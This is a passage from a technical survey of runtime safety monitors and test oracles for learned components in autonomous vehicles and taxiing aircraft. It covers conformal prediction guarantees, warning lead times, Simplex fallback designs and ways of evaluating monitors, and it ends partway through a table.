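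The disagreement matters most when engineers decide whether a monitor is good enough. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that checking a correctness monitor may require only testing whether it flags artificially altered data as unfamiliar. A monitor could pass this test perfectly and still miss most of a network's errors on ordinary roads.

### Do monitors need access to the network?

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) provides measurements on both questions by comparing monitors on two driving models. LaneSegNet draws a map of the surrounding lanes from camera images, and VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds. A lane map counted as a failure if its lanes were on average more than half a metre out of place. A planned path counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path,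 or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided.

The scores below are the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| What the monitor uses | Learns from labelled failures? | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How unusual the network's internal activity is | No | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.50 to 0.53 |
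| The internal activity itself | Yes | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| The model's output (for VAD, also the car's motion and the driving command) | Yes | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Internal activity and output | Yes | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Unfamiliarity was useless for monitoring the planner. This fits the results of Naziri and colleagues, whose searches around unfamiliar images found many more collisions than random choice in one driving system but hardly any more in another. However, Advani and colleagues took their test images from the same collections as the training images, so few can have been very unfamiliar. Images from a different city or climate might have given these monitors more to detect.

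Access to the network's internal activity brought no measurable benefit once the monitor had the outputs, which helps engineers who buy a driving model and can't look inside it. VAD failed in 31% of all frames. When the monitors discarded the riskiest fifth of frames, the failure rate in the rest was 20% for the monitor using internal activity and 17% for the one using outputs.

The output monitor had an advantage because its input included the planned path, which the label depended on. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that depend on things the monitor had no data on. For paths that crossed the edge of the road, the output monitor still did better (0.82 against 0.78). For paths that came within a metre of another road user, the two were equal but not very good, at about 0.70. Coming that close to another road user is a label closer to actual danger than distance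 from the human driver's path.

A monitor can also score well just by detecting that the car is turning. In one test, monitors had to predict whether the planned path pointed more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's. Most of these failures happen in turns, so a monitor that received only the command (such as "turn left") scored 0.80. Within sharp bends, where a warning would be most useful, all the monitors performed close to chance. VAD never drove the car in these tests, so they don't show whether a bad plan would have caused an accident or been corrected by the next plan.

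### Describing the conditions in which a system is safe

A monitor can also use conditions such as the weather, rather than the images, to judge whether the whole system will work. Torfah and colleagues used the VerifAI toolkit to build such a monitor for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network. TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centreline, and a controller steers the aircraft using that estimate.

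They ran 500 simulations with different times of day, clouds, rain and starting positions. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. They labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would meet this requirement in at least eight of the ten time steps starting five steps later, so that an alarm would come early enough for a pilot to take over. They then trained a decision tree to predict the label from the conditions alone, and weighted the training towards false alarms to miss fewer dangerous situations.

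The tree raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway in front of the camera and TaxiNet's estimates went wrong. It raised far fewer alarms on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many simulations near the 1,000-foot markers. Black skid marks covered the centreline there, and nothing in the tree's input described them. When the researchers added skid marks to the data, a new tree raised an alarm after ten time steps on a marked stretch, and a simulated pilot steered the aircraft back. On a real airfield, the information about skid marks would also have to come from a reliable source. If a second camera network detected them, it would need a monitor too.

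In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a NASA study of a similar system, He and Schumann (2024) found the same afternoon problem. The network they analysed had learned only from images taken at 9 a.m., and its success rate fell sharply after 2 p.m. They turned this finding into a readable rule that the system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. Their monitor checks this rule along with about 30 others in temporal logic, some of which require that the network's output neither freeze nor jump about.

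Another rule deals with dirt on the camera lens. The system has two networks, and the better one fails if dirt covers certain parts of the image. The other is worse overall but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when dirt appears there. A further rule limits how often the system switches between the networks.

These monitors come closest to predicting whether the system will violate a requirement, because engineers derive them from what the aircraft did in simulation. They are also easy to inspect, but they are coarse. The time limit bans every afternoon, even cloudy ones when the system might work, and allows every late morning. The monitors can also go out of date. In earlier work on TaxiNet, retraining on afternoon images removed the problem with shadows, and after such an update a ban on clear afternoons would serve no purpose.

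### When a component's uncertainty matters to the whole system

Both networks that He and Schumann studied made systematic errors. One was slightly off when the aircraft was on one side of the centreline, and the other was far off when it was on the opposite side. The aircraft still stayed on course with either network because the controller could cope with the errors, so an alarm for every wrong estimate would have interrupted a working system.

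Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, argue that an uncertainty measure has no meaning on its own, only through what the rest of the system does with it. They start from a requirement on the whole system:

$$P(C(u) > c) < \alpha$$

Here $u$ is the system's final command, $C(u)$ is its cost (for example, how close it brings the car to others), and $c$ and $\alpha$ are limits that the designer chooses. From this they derive a condition that links the system's performance to how well the uncertainty measure tracks the component's errors and how the later components respond to that measure.

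A simplified example shows why both matter. Suppose the limit $\alpha$ is 0.5%, a detector makes a serious error in 2% of situations, and 40% of these errors lead to a violation if the car doesn't react.

| Share of errors with high uncertainty | Risk of a violation per error if the car reacts | Violations overall |
|---|---|---|
| Any, but the planner ignores uncertainty | – | 0.8% |
| 75% | 4% | 0.26% |
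| 100% | 30% | 0.6% |

In the last row, the uncertainty measure is perfect, but the system still breaks the requirement because the planner reacts too weakly. The imperfect measure in the row above is good enough because the planner uses it well. An engineer with the system in the last row should therefore improve the planner, but could not learn this by testing the detector alone.

Deglurkar and colleagues also propose a way to test whether using uncertainty makes a system more robust. They search for all the disturbances to the input, such as sensor errors of different sizes, at which the average cost stays below a limit. The larger this set, the more robust the system. For example, a car that slows down when its forecasts of other vehicles' movements are uncertain might tolerate position errors of up to 1.5 metres, compared with 1 metre for a car that ignores uncertainty. The car that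 uses uncertainty might also drive more slowly than necessary when the sensors are accurate, so designers must weigh the extra robustness against performance in normal conditions. Deglurkar and colleagues applied both analyses to a self-driving system and to a system that detects aircraft or vehicles entering a runway by mistake.

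## Forecasting a violation early enough to act on it

A warning that a planner or detector is failing only helps if there is still time to prevent the violation. Lead time is the time between an oracle's alarm and the violation it warns of. Counted from the measurement that triggers the alarm, it has to cover three things:

$$t_{\text{lead}} \geq t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{recover}}$$

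The oracle needs time to compute its verdict, a person or program needs time to decide what to do, and the system needs time to get back to safety.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry that its planner is wrongly ignoring, and the property is that the car never comes within 2 metres of another vehicle. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop. At its present speed it would cover those 40 metres in 2 seconds, so it has to start braking at least 2 seconds before the violation would otherwise happen. With plausible values for the other delays, the budget is:

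| | Automatic braking | Driver takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the verdict | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Deciding | 0 s | 3 s |
| Building up brake pressure | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Braking | 2 s | 2 s |
| Lead time needed | 2.3 s | 5.3 s |

If the alarm came only 1 second before the violation, as in the main test of the lane-change classifiers, automatic braking would start with 14 metres left, and the car would still be travelling at about 16 m/s when it broke the rule.

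The braking part of the time budget is $v/2b$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the braking deceleration. With $b = 5$ m/s², it rises to 3 seconds at 30 m/s, and it doubles on a slippery road where the car can brake only half as hard. A lead time that is ample in town can therefore be too short on a motorway. But forecasts usually become less accurate further ahead, so requiring more lead time than the system needs will lead to more false alarms or more missed violations.

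### Forecasting a safety measure

A monitor can raise an alarm earlier by forecasting the number that the property depends on. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand do this for a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of the runway centreline. Their safety measure is the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline minus 5 metres. This is robustness with the sign reversed, so a value of zero or more is a violation.

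The forecasting model receives recent values of the safety measure, recent outputs of the learned component, and a description of the situation, such as the time of day and the cloud cover. It needs neither the camera images nor access to the inside of the network. For each of the next few seconds it produces a probability distribution instead of a single number. The monitor raises an alarm if a chosen high percentile of the safety measure reaches zero. For example, the forecast distances might be:

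| Seconds ahead | Median distance (m) | 99.5th percentile (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The median stays below 5 metres, so a monitor that used it would raise no alarm, but one that used the 99.5th percentile would, because there is a small chance of a violation in three seconds.

The researchers ran 1,996 taxiing simulations, lasting 200 seconds on average, with TinyTaxiNet, an open-source version of Boeing's network. They added a second rule requiring the aircraft's heading to stay within 5 degrees of the centreline. They also used 175 short episodes of a simulated car keeping to its lane in clear weather, fog, rain and snow.

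They compared four forecasting models. DeepAR forecasts one second at a time and uses each forecast as input for the next. It can't take in the learned component's outputs, but the researchers included it because it does well in forecasting benchmarks. The other three (Seq2Seq, MQCNN and the Temporal Fusion Transformer) use all the data and forecast every second at once. These are the results for violations within the next 3 seconds, using the 99.5th percentile:

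| Model | Aircraft distance: recall / precision | Aircraft heading: recall / precision | Car in lane: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 96.6% / 96.7% | 56.4% / 26.1% | 95.5% / 50.5% |
| DeepAR | 100.0% / 71.2% | 74.6% / 11.8% | 91.1% / 61.0% |
| MQCNN | 97.9% / 95.6% | 73.8% / 24.9% | 98.5% / 46.0% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 100.0% / 92.4% | 93.2% / 30.8% | 98.5% / 60.5% |

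The Temporal Fusion Transformer did best overall, but more than two thirds of its heading alarms were false. Using the median instead of the 99.5th percentile raised the share of correct heading alarms to 80%, but the model then caught only 62% of the violations.

The nearly perfect results for distance are less impressive than they look. The published counts imply about 49,000 three-second windows with a violation, or about 47 for each run that had one. The test data was only the last fifth of each run, about 40 seconds on average, so most of these aircraft must have been too far from the centreline almost the whole time. In many runs the network had mistaken an imaginary line, parallel to the centreline and more than 5 metres away, for the real one. It is easy to forecast that an aircraft following the wrong line will still be following it in three seconds. Heading violations took up only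 about five windows per run, so the heading results are better evidence of early warning. The models had also trained on the earlier parts of the same runs, so neither result shows how they would perform on a new run.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer did best. It has two clear advantages over DeepAR: it uses the component's outputs, and it doesn't build each forecast on the errors of the one before. Seq2Seq and MQCNN share both advantages, however, and the experiment doesn't isolate why the transformer outperformed them. A plausible reason is its attention mechanism, which can relate any two moments in the recent past directly. Transformers also tend to need a lot of data, and this one's lead was smaller on the car, where the dataset was less than 1% of the size.

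When the researchers extended the horizon to 12 seconds, DeepAR became the most accurate model, but it was still less accurate than the transformer had been at 3 seconds. DeepAR was also slower than the other models, which took about 2 milliseconds per forecast at every horizon. It took 10 milliseconds with a 12-second horizon and 36 seconds of history, and much longer with more history. Sharifi et al. cite 10 milliseconds as the limit for the controller of an autonomous racing car. They measured the forecast times on a data-centre processor, so a vehicle's own computer might be slower.

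The 3-second horizon is based on the time a person needs to take over at about 50 km/h, which is at least 3 seconds. But a driver who takes 3 seconds to respond to a 3-second warning takes over just as the violation happens. In the braking example, a 3-second forecast leaves enough time for automatic braking, but a driver would need more than 2 seconds of additional warning.

### A forecast with a guarantee

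When a neural network forecasts a 99.5th percentile, nothing ensures that the real value will exceed it only once in 200 times. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that provides such an assurance by measuring how wrong the forecasts were on runs with a known outcome. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to properties in signal temporal logic:

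1. Train any forecasting model on one set of runs, and keep $K$ other runs for calibration.
2. Pause each calibration run at the same time $t$, forecast the rest of it, and compute the predicted robustness $\hat\rho_i$.
3. Compute the actual robustness $\rho_i$ from the complete run, and record the error $R_i = \hat\rho_i - \rho_i$. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Choose a permitted error rate $\delta$, sort the errors, and take the $p$-th smallest as the margin $C$, where $p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$.
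5. In operation, subtract $C$ from the predicted robustness. If the result is above zero, report that the run will satisfy the property. Otherwise, raise an alarm.

With 99 calibration runs and a permitted error rate of 5%, $p$ is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the margin is the 95th smallest error.

The proof is short. Suppose the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, and put its error in a list with the other 99. Nothing distinguishes the new run from the rest, so its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside). It has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and in that case it can't be larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99. Therefore

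$$P(\rho \geq \hat\rho - C) \geq 1 - \delta$$

If the property is about headway and the margin is 0.2 seconds, a predicted robustness of 0.3 gives a lower bound of 0.1, and the monitor reports that the car will satisfy the property. A predicted robustness of 0.15 gives a lower bound of −0.05, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the forecast itself predicts no violation.

The guarantee holds even if the forecasting model is poor, though a poor model's large errors lead to a large margin and many alarms. With a permitted error rate of 5%, the method needs at least 19 calibration runs. With fewer, the formula requires an error larger than any in the list, so the margin becomes infinite.

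### What the 95% covers

The 95% guarantee is an average over both new runs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration runs and the random choice of calibration runs. It doesn't mean that this particular run has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose the margin always covers the error on dry roads but only half the time in rain. If 90% of runs are on dry roads and 10% are in rain, the margin covers the error in 95% of runs overall, so the guarantee holds despite the much lower coverage in rain.

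The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5 in 100 runs get a "satisfied" report from the monitor and then violate the property. This doesn't mean that 95% of the "satisfied" reports are correct. If the monitor reports "satisfied" for only 20 runs in 100, five of those 20 could still violate the property, so a quarter of the reports could be wrong.

The proof also covers only one forecast at one fixed time, so the risk of error adds up over repeated checks, as it did for the lane-change classifiers. To keep the total risk for ten forecasts within 5%, an engineer can set each forecast's permitted error rate to 0.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration runs. Alternatively, they can record the largest forecast error across all ten forecasts in each calibration run and sort these maximums. This keeps the minimum at 19 runs but usually gives a larger margin than a single forecast would need.

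Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that must not drop below 750 metres in the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs, the margin covered the error in 96 of 100 test runs. On a simulated car going round a long bend, with 200 calibration runs, the margin covered the error in 95 of 100 test runs for each of two controllers. These results agree closely with the theory, as expected when the test runs come from the same simulator with the same settings as the calibration runs.

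They also propose a version that helps engineers find the cause of an alarm. It puts a margin around the forecast position at each future time step, then computes the worst robustness within those margins to show which part of the formula is at risk. The permitted error rate is divided among all the future time steps. Each of the aircraft's 200 steps gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The researchers had too few runs to use this version on the car.

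### When operating conditions change

If the calibration runs took place on dry roads and it's now snowing, the new run's error is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the calibration errors. It will probably be one of the largest, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Several methods restore a guarantee under distribution shift, each under a different assumption.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume that the engineers know an upper limit on the size of the shift. One measure of size is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any one event. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the monitor can make up for it by using a higher rank:

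$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\epsilon) \rceil$$

With 99 calibration runs, a permitted error rate of 5% and a shift of up to 3%, the margin is the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. If the shift could be as large as 5%, no finite margin can guarantee 95%, however many calibration runs there are.

The limit is also hard to know. Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment with a simulated robot arm in which the shift moved the box's starting position by just 1 centimetre. They estimated the distance by comparing hundreds of runs from before and after the change. An engineer with hundreds of runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those instead.

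*When Environments Shift* (2026) instead assumes that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, captures the change. A generative model produces synthetic runs for the observed density, and the planner calibrates on them. The guarantee then depends on how realistic those runs are, and it can still fail if something changes that the measured quantity doesn't capture, such as ice.

Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the margin after errors during operation and shrinks it after a series of correct forecasts. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses it to predict collisions with walls and other vehicles, and measures how many time steps each alarm precedes the violation. The method works under any shift, but its guarantee is weaker because it concerns the share of errors over a long period, so the monitor could make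 many errors in the first minutes of a snowstorm and still meet it.

### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response is to log the alarm. This needs no lead time and helps developers find faults, but it doesn't protect anyone during the run. A warning to a person can prevent the violation if the person is alert and the lead time is long enough for them to react.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a case where a warning was not enough. A student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, and at that rate it would have hit the ground within another 9 seconds or so. An audible warning sounded, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond, so no lead time would have been long enough.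 The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system took over and pulled it out of the dive. That system continually compares the path of a standard recovery (roll upright, then climb) with a map of the terrain, and it acts only when waiting longer would leave too little room.

Engineers call the general form of this idea the Simplex architecture. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which an unverified advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simpler backup controller can take over to keep it safe. For the car approaching the lorry, the backup could be a program that brakes in a straight line.

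This design makes forecasting much easier because the monitor doesn't have to predict what the learned planner will do over the next five seconds. It only has to check that the backup could still stop the car in time if the planner did the worst thing possible for one more control cycle, about a tenth of a second. That calculation uses the car's speed and brakes, which engineers understand well, but it still requires a reliable measurement of the distance to the lorry.

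The original design requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood and colleagues replace that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In their simulations, the checks prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the learned controller after the danger has passed, and retrains it during operation to make it safer.

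*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports tests in which 83 of 180 faulty runs left the safe region when nothing intervened. Stopping a robot arm at the alarm kept it safe, but the arm then didn't finish its task.

### Switching in aviation

Aircraft certification normally relies on tracing every piece of code to a requirement, which is impossible for a neural network's weights. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer et al., 2020) proposes certifying the architecture around the network instead. Collins Aerospace's slides on the same project, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), explain that the network may still behave in surprising ways, but monitors detect this and switch to a safe alternative, so the surprises don't affect the aircraft's safety. The slides connect the design to an existing standard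 for drones with "complex functions", which recommends limiting what such functions can make an aircraft do.

The team demonstrated this on Boeing's taxiing system. According to the project's page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the researchers simulated a defect in the learned component, and the monitors intervened and kept the system safe. The demonstration showed that the parts work together, but it used only one kind of simulated defect, so it didn't show how often the monitors would miss real defects.

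Later taxiing studies have given more precise results, though still in simulators. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) used a network trained on clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into each run, the network's position estimates went wrong at once, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. Adding a calibrated monitor and a fallback let them guarantee safety with few false alarms, using orders of magnitude fewer examples than they needed to train the network.

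They also point out that a fallback isn't always available. For example, a delivery drone whose camera system fails can't land safely if it is above a busy road. Their controller therefore plans two paths at every step, one for the mission and one that reaches a safe place using only the sensors that would still work after a failure. Both paths begin with the same move, so the drone can always switch. In a simulation, the drone slowed down before the road and crossed only when it had found a way to land on the far side. A version that looked for a fallback only after the failure had to crash-land on the road.

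Ground collision avoidance shows that automatic switching can work in real flight, but it overrides a human pilot and relies on terrain maps and conventional sensors. Switching away from a learned component is harder, because the monitor has to detect errors in the component's representation of its surroundings. He and Schumann designed their analysis and monitors for the taxiing system to help meet European Union Aviation Safety Agency guidelines, which set numerous objectives for machine-learning systems. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still presented Simplex-style switching as part of a research agenda, intended to complement testing and verification rather than replace them.

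### When intervening changes the runs

A monitor that acts on its own forecasts undermines their guarantee. The guarantee covers runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs, in which nobody intervened. If the monitor can apply a car's brakes, for example, the car brakes earlier and more often. Drivers behind it react, other cars cut into the longer gaps, and pedestrians cross where they would have waited. The resulting runs come from a different distribution, even if the roads and the weather are the same.

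In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) took a model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will show after the arm's next movement, and calibrated a margin to cover the model's error 90% of the time. They then changed how often the data contained large movements, but kept the same model and arm. In the strongest case, the margin covered the error only 55% of the time.

Reweighting the calibration data restored the rate to 91%. Under this scheme, a movement three times as common under the new policy counts three times as much. This works if the same movement in the same situation still has the same outcome, and if the calibration data includes every kind of movement that the new policy makes. Reweighting also made the data less informative, so 500 calibration examples were worth only about 73 unweighted ones. The experiment resampled 192 recorded movements and predicted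 one step ahead. Over a whole run, a new policy also leads the robot into different situations, which the weights must account for.

Sinha and colleagues have a neater answer for a monitor with a fallback. Up to the first alarm, the monitor has changed nothing, and after it, safety depends on the fallback instead of the forecast. So the only thing to guarantee is that the alarm comes no later than the first serious perception error. They collect calibration runs with the fallback already connected, triggered by a perfect monitor that has access to the true position, and calibrate on the moment of the first error in each run. The system then stays safe with probability at least

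$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the number of calibration runs that contained a serious error. With 99 such runs and $\delta$ at 4%, this is 95%. The answer is convincing as long as the environment is the same in calibration and operation and the fallback works. But it requires many examples of failure, which are rare in a mature system, and the true position, which is easy to get only in a simulator or on a test site.

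Other methods deal with planned changes to the controller. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which a car's plan depends on how far a pedestrian might stray from the predicted path, and that distance depends on the car's plan. They start with a very cautious plan, such as one that allows for 2 metres of deviation, and observe many runs. If the pedestrians stay within 1.2 metres as often as required, the next plan can use that figure plus a margin for their reaction to the new plan, proportional to the size of the change in the plan. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same approach to other kinds of controller.

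Both need a known limit on how much a change in the controller can affect the outcome, and nobody has measured one for real pedestrians. The approach also suits small updates between runs better than emergency braking during a run, where the change is so large that the extra margin might be too big to be useful.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives up the guarantee for each run and instead adjusts the margin as errors occur. It shows that the long-run error rate will be correct if, after enough mistakes, the system can always return to safer behaviour with smaller prediction errors. This is reasonable for a legged robot that misjudges the ground and stumbles, but much less attractive for a car, whose first mistake may be a collision.

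The method also relies on checking afterwards whether each forecast was right, and an intervention can make that impossible. If a monitor predicts a collision, the car brakes and no collision follows, the log looks the same whether the alarm prevented an accident or was false. In a simulator, testers can repeat the run with the brakes disconnected from the monitor and see whether the car collides. If the simulator is flaky, they have to repeat the run many times.

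## How to test the oracle itself

An oracle can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. To measure how often it does either, testers need runs whose correct verdict they already know. On such runs, the random forest that Litton and colleagues trained on lane changes caught 99% of violations (its recall), and 95% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Testers can also measure the false alarm rate, the share of correct runs that set off an alarm. If the test data had the same mix of safe and unsafe paths as the whole dataset, the forest raised about 11 false alarms on 770 safe paths, a rate of 1.4%.

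Some researchers instead report the share of alarms that are false, which is 5% here. Rates also depend on what counts as a run. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, appear to count every time step of a simulation separately. Their lowest rates, around 0.5%, are below 1.4%, but at ten steps per second they mean an average of one false alert every 20 seconds of driving.

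### When failures are rare

Recall and the false alarm rate don't depend on how common violations are, but precision does. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false alarm rate and $q$ the share of runs with a violation, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rq}{rq + f(1-q)}$$

Suppose that on the road, one lane change in 10,000 leads to a collision, compared with 21% of those in the dataset. A million lane changes then include 100 collisions, and a classifier with 99% recall predicts 99 of them:

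| False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, from the counts above | 99 | about 14,200 | 0.7% |
| 0.19%, or 1 in 520 | 99 | about 1,900 | 5% |

The lower rate comes from the test on routine paths, where the forest misclassified one path in 520. Routine paths are closer to ordinary traffic, but that forest was trained only on the near-identical pairs, so the bottom row combines results from two different classifiers.

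At the higher rate, a driver who encounters 20 such lane changes a day would get a false alarm about twice a week. The first real warning would come after roughly 500 days and 140 false alarms. At the lower rate, the driver would get a false alarm about every 26 days, or about 19 before the first real warning. A driver who has learned to ignore warnings by then gets no benefit from the 99% recall.

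The 5% precision is also very uncertain because it is based on a single error. With one error in 520, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is about 0.005% to 1.1%, so the precision could be anywhere from 0.9% to 67%. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 safe lane changes without a false alarm.

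A second check can remove many false alarms. *Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (2020) runs a fast monitor on everything and a slower, more accurate one only on the fast monitor's alarms. If the fast monitor raises an alarm 1% of the time, the slower one can skip the other 99%. For lane changes, a second monitor that rejected 99% of the false alarms and kept all the correct ones would raise the precision from 0.7% to 41%. However, it can't catch violations that the first monitor missed. Such misses are much less tolerable for collisions than when developers are looking for a recurring bug, because a monitor that misses 90% of the bug's occurrences will still find it in about ten times as long.

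### Planted faults and human judges

Testers can plant faults in a system and count how many the oracle detects. The share it detects is called the mutation score, and 12 of the 22 studies in Fontes and Gay's review used it. An oracle that raises an alarm on every run has a perfect mutation score, so testers also have to measure false alarms on the unmodified system. Some planted faults have no effect, and counting them as misses would make the score misleadingly low. In the water plant study, 609 of the 700 mutants never changed the water levels.

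If an oracle relies on sensors, the planted faults should include sensor faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides a toolkit for injecting sensor faults and a classification of them that includes frozen camera frames, delayed data and miscalibration.

Testers can also ask people to judge a sample of runs without showing them the oracle's verdicts. If people judge only runs with an alarm, testers can estimate precision but not recall. Random samples of the other runs don't help much when misses are rare. If the oracle has wrongly passed 10 runs in 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any of them. It is more efficient to oversample runs that nearly violated the property, or on which two oracles disagree, and correct for the oversampling in the estimate.

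Percentage agreement with people is a poor measure of an oracle's quality. If one run in 10,000 is bad, an oracle that always reports "satisfied" agrees with a perfect judge 99.99% of the time. People also make mistakes, and in the Daikon study they misclassified half of the incorrect rules. Researchers now raise the same issues about language models used as judges.

After deployment, logs can reveal failures that the oracle missed. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend storing the logs and recalibrating monitors regularly, as routine maintenance. But someone has to notice the failure first, for example because a driver took over or a car was damaged.

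### Comparing oracles on equal terms

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the systems, failures and lead times differ. In 2021 Fontes and Gay complained that research on learned oracles had no common benchmark.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) compares several learned monitors on the same problems. Each monitor estimates the risk of a violation, and the researchers compare its estimates with those of a reference monitor. Two of the monitors use hidden Markov models, which describe a system that moves at random between states that an observer can't see directly. One uses ordinary probabilities, and the other (the iHMM) uses ranges of probabilities to allow for limited data. These are the times for one of the problems:

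| Monitor | Time to learn | Time per risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| iHMM, with refinement | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal prediction | 345 s, on a graphics processor | 1.6 ms |

On the two largest problems, which model an airport, every monitor's estimates were far from the reference. The iHMM erred on the safe side, unlike the ordinary Markov models, but the researchers draw no strong conclusions from this. A reference monitor makes the comparison fair, but it limits the benchmark to systems for which someone can build one, and nobody has one for city traffic.

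### Replacing a module's output with a perfect one

Some oracles also identify which part of a system caused a failure. Testers can check such a diagnosis by repairing the suspected part and running the same situation again.

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) did this with Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the Carla simulator. Pylot has four modules in a chain. Perception locates objects, prediction forecasts their movements, planning chooses a path, and control steers and brakes. The oracle attributes a collision to a module if only that module made an error in the half second before impact.

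Because each module depends on the ones before it, the oracle judges planning and prediction relative to their inputs. Planning is at fault if its path runs through the predicted position of another vehicle, even if that prediction is wrong. To judge a prediction, the oracle compares it with the other vehicle's true path, shifted by the perception module's error.

To test these diagnoses, the researchers repeated every collision that the oracle had blamed on a single module. From that module's first error in the half-second window, they replaced its output with a "perfect" one and checked whether the car still crashed. The counts are averages over three repetitions:

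| Module | Replacement | Collisions blamed on it | Collisions avoided | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | True positions from the simulator | 55.3 | 49.3 | 89.2% |
| Prediction | The paths that other vehicles actually took | 75.3 | 67.3 | 89.3% |
| Planning | Immediate braking | 71.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Control | Immediate braking | 14.3 | 14.3 | 100% |

The results for perception and prediction are good evidence that the oracle usually identifies a module whose errors affected the outcome. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining 11% to planning and control, which can make unsafe decisions even with correct information.

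The 100% rates are much weaker evidence. Immediate braking can prevent a collision even if the perception module overlooked a vehicle. A more informative test would apply the same braking to collisions blamed on perception. If it prevented those too, the 100% rates would show only that braking works. Half a second of braking at 8 m/s² reduces a car's speed by only 4 m/s, so many of these collisions were probably slow or glancing.

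The test doesn't measure what the oracle misses, because the researchers repeated only the collisions that the oracle traced to one module. In an earlier experiment with two other test generators, the same kind of diagnosis failed to trace 237 of 363 collisions to any one module. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting one module might have prevented some of these. They also don't report repeating the collisions without replacing a module, which would show how many disappear by chance, although they ran Carla in a synchronised mode to reduce such variation.

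The same paper also measured how often errors in one module cause the whole car to fail. The researchers added moderate random errors to one module's output in 100 uneventful runs, and on average at most 17% of the runs failed. An oracle that predicted collisions from these errors would therefore give mostly false alarms.

### Results that go out of date

Terrosi and colleagues showed that an oracle's performance can get worse even though nobody has changed the oracle. They trained a neural network to drive in Carla and saved five successive versions. A separate monitor used a laser scanner (LiDAR), which the network didn't have, and a hand-written rule about braking distance. The researchers replayed each crash with the monitor's emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds, and called the share of crashes it prevented its coverage. These are the results for two versions in heavy vehicle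 traffic:

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
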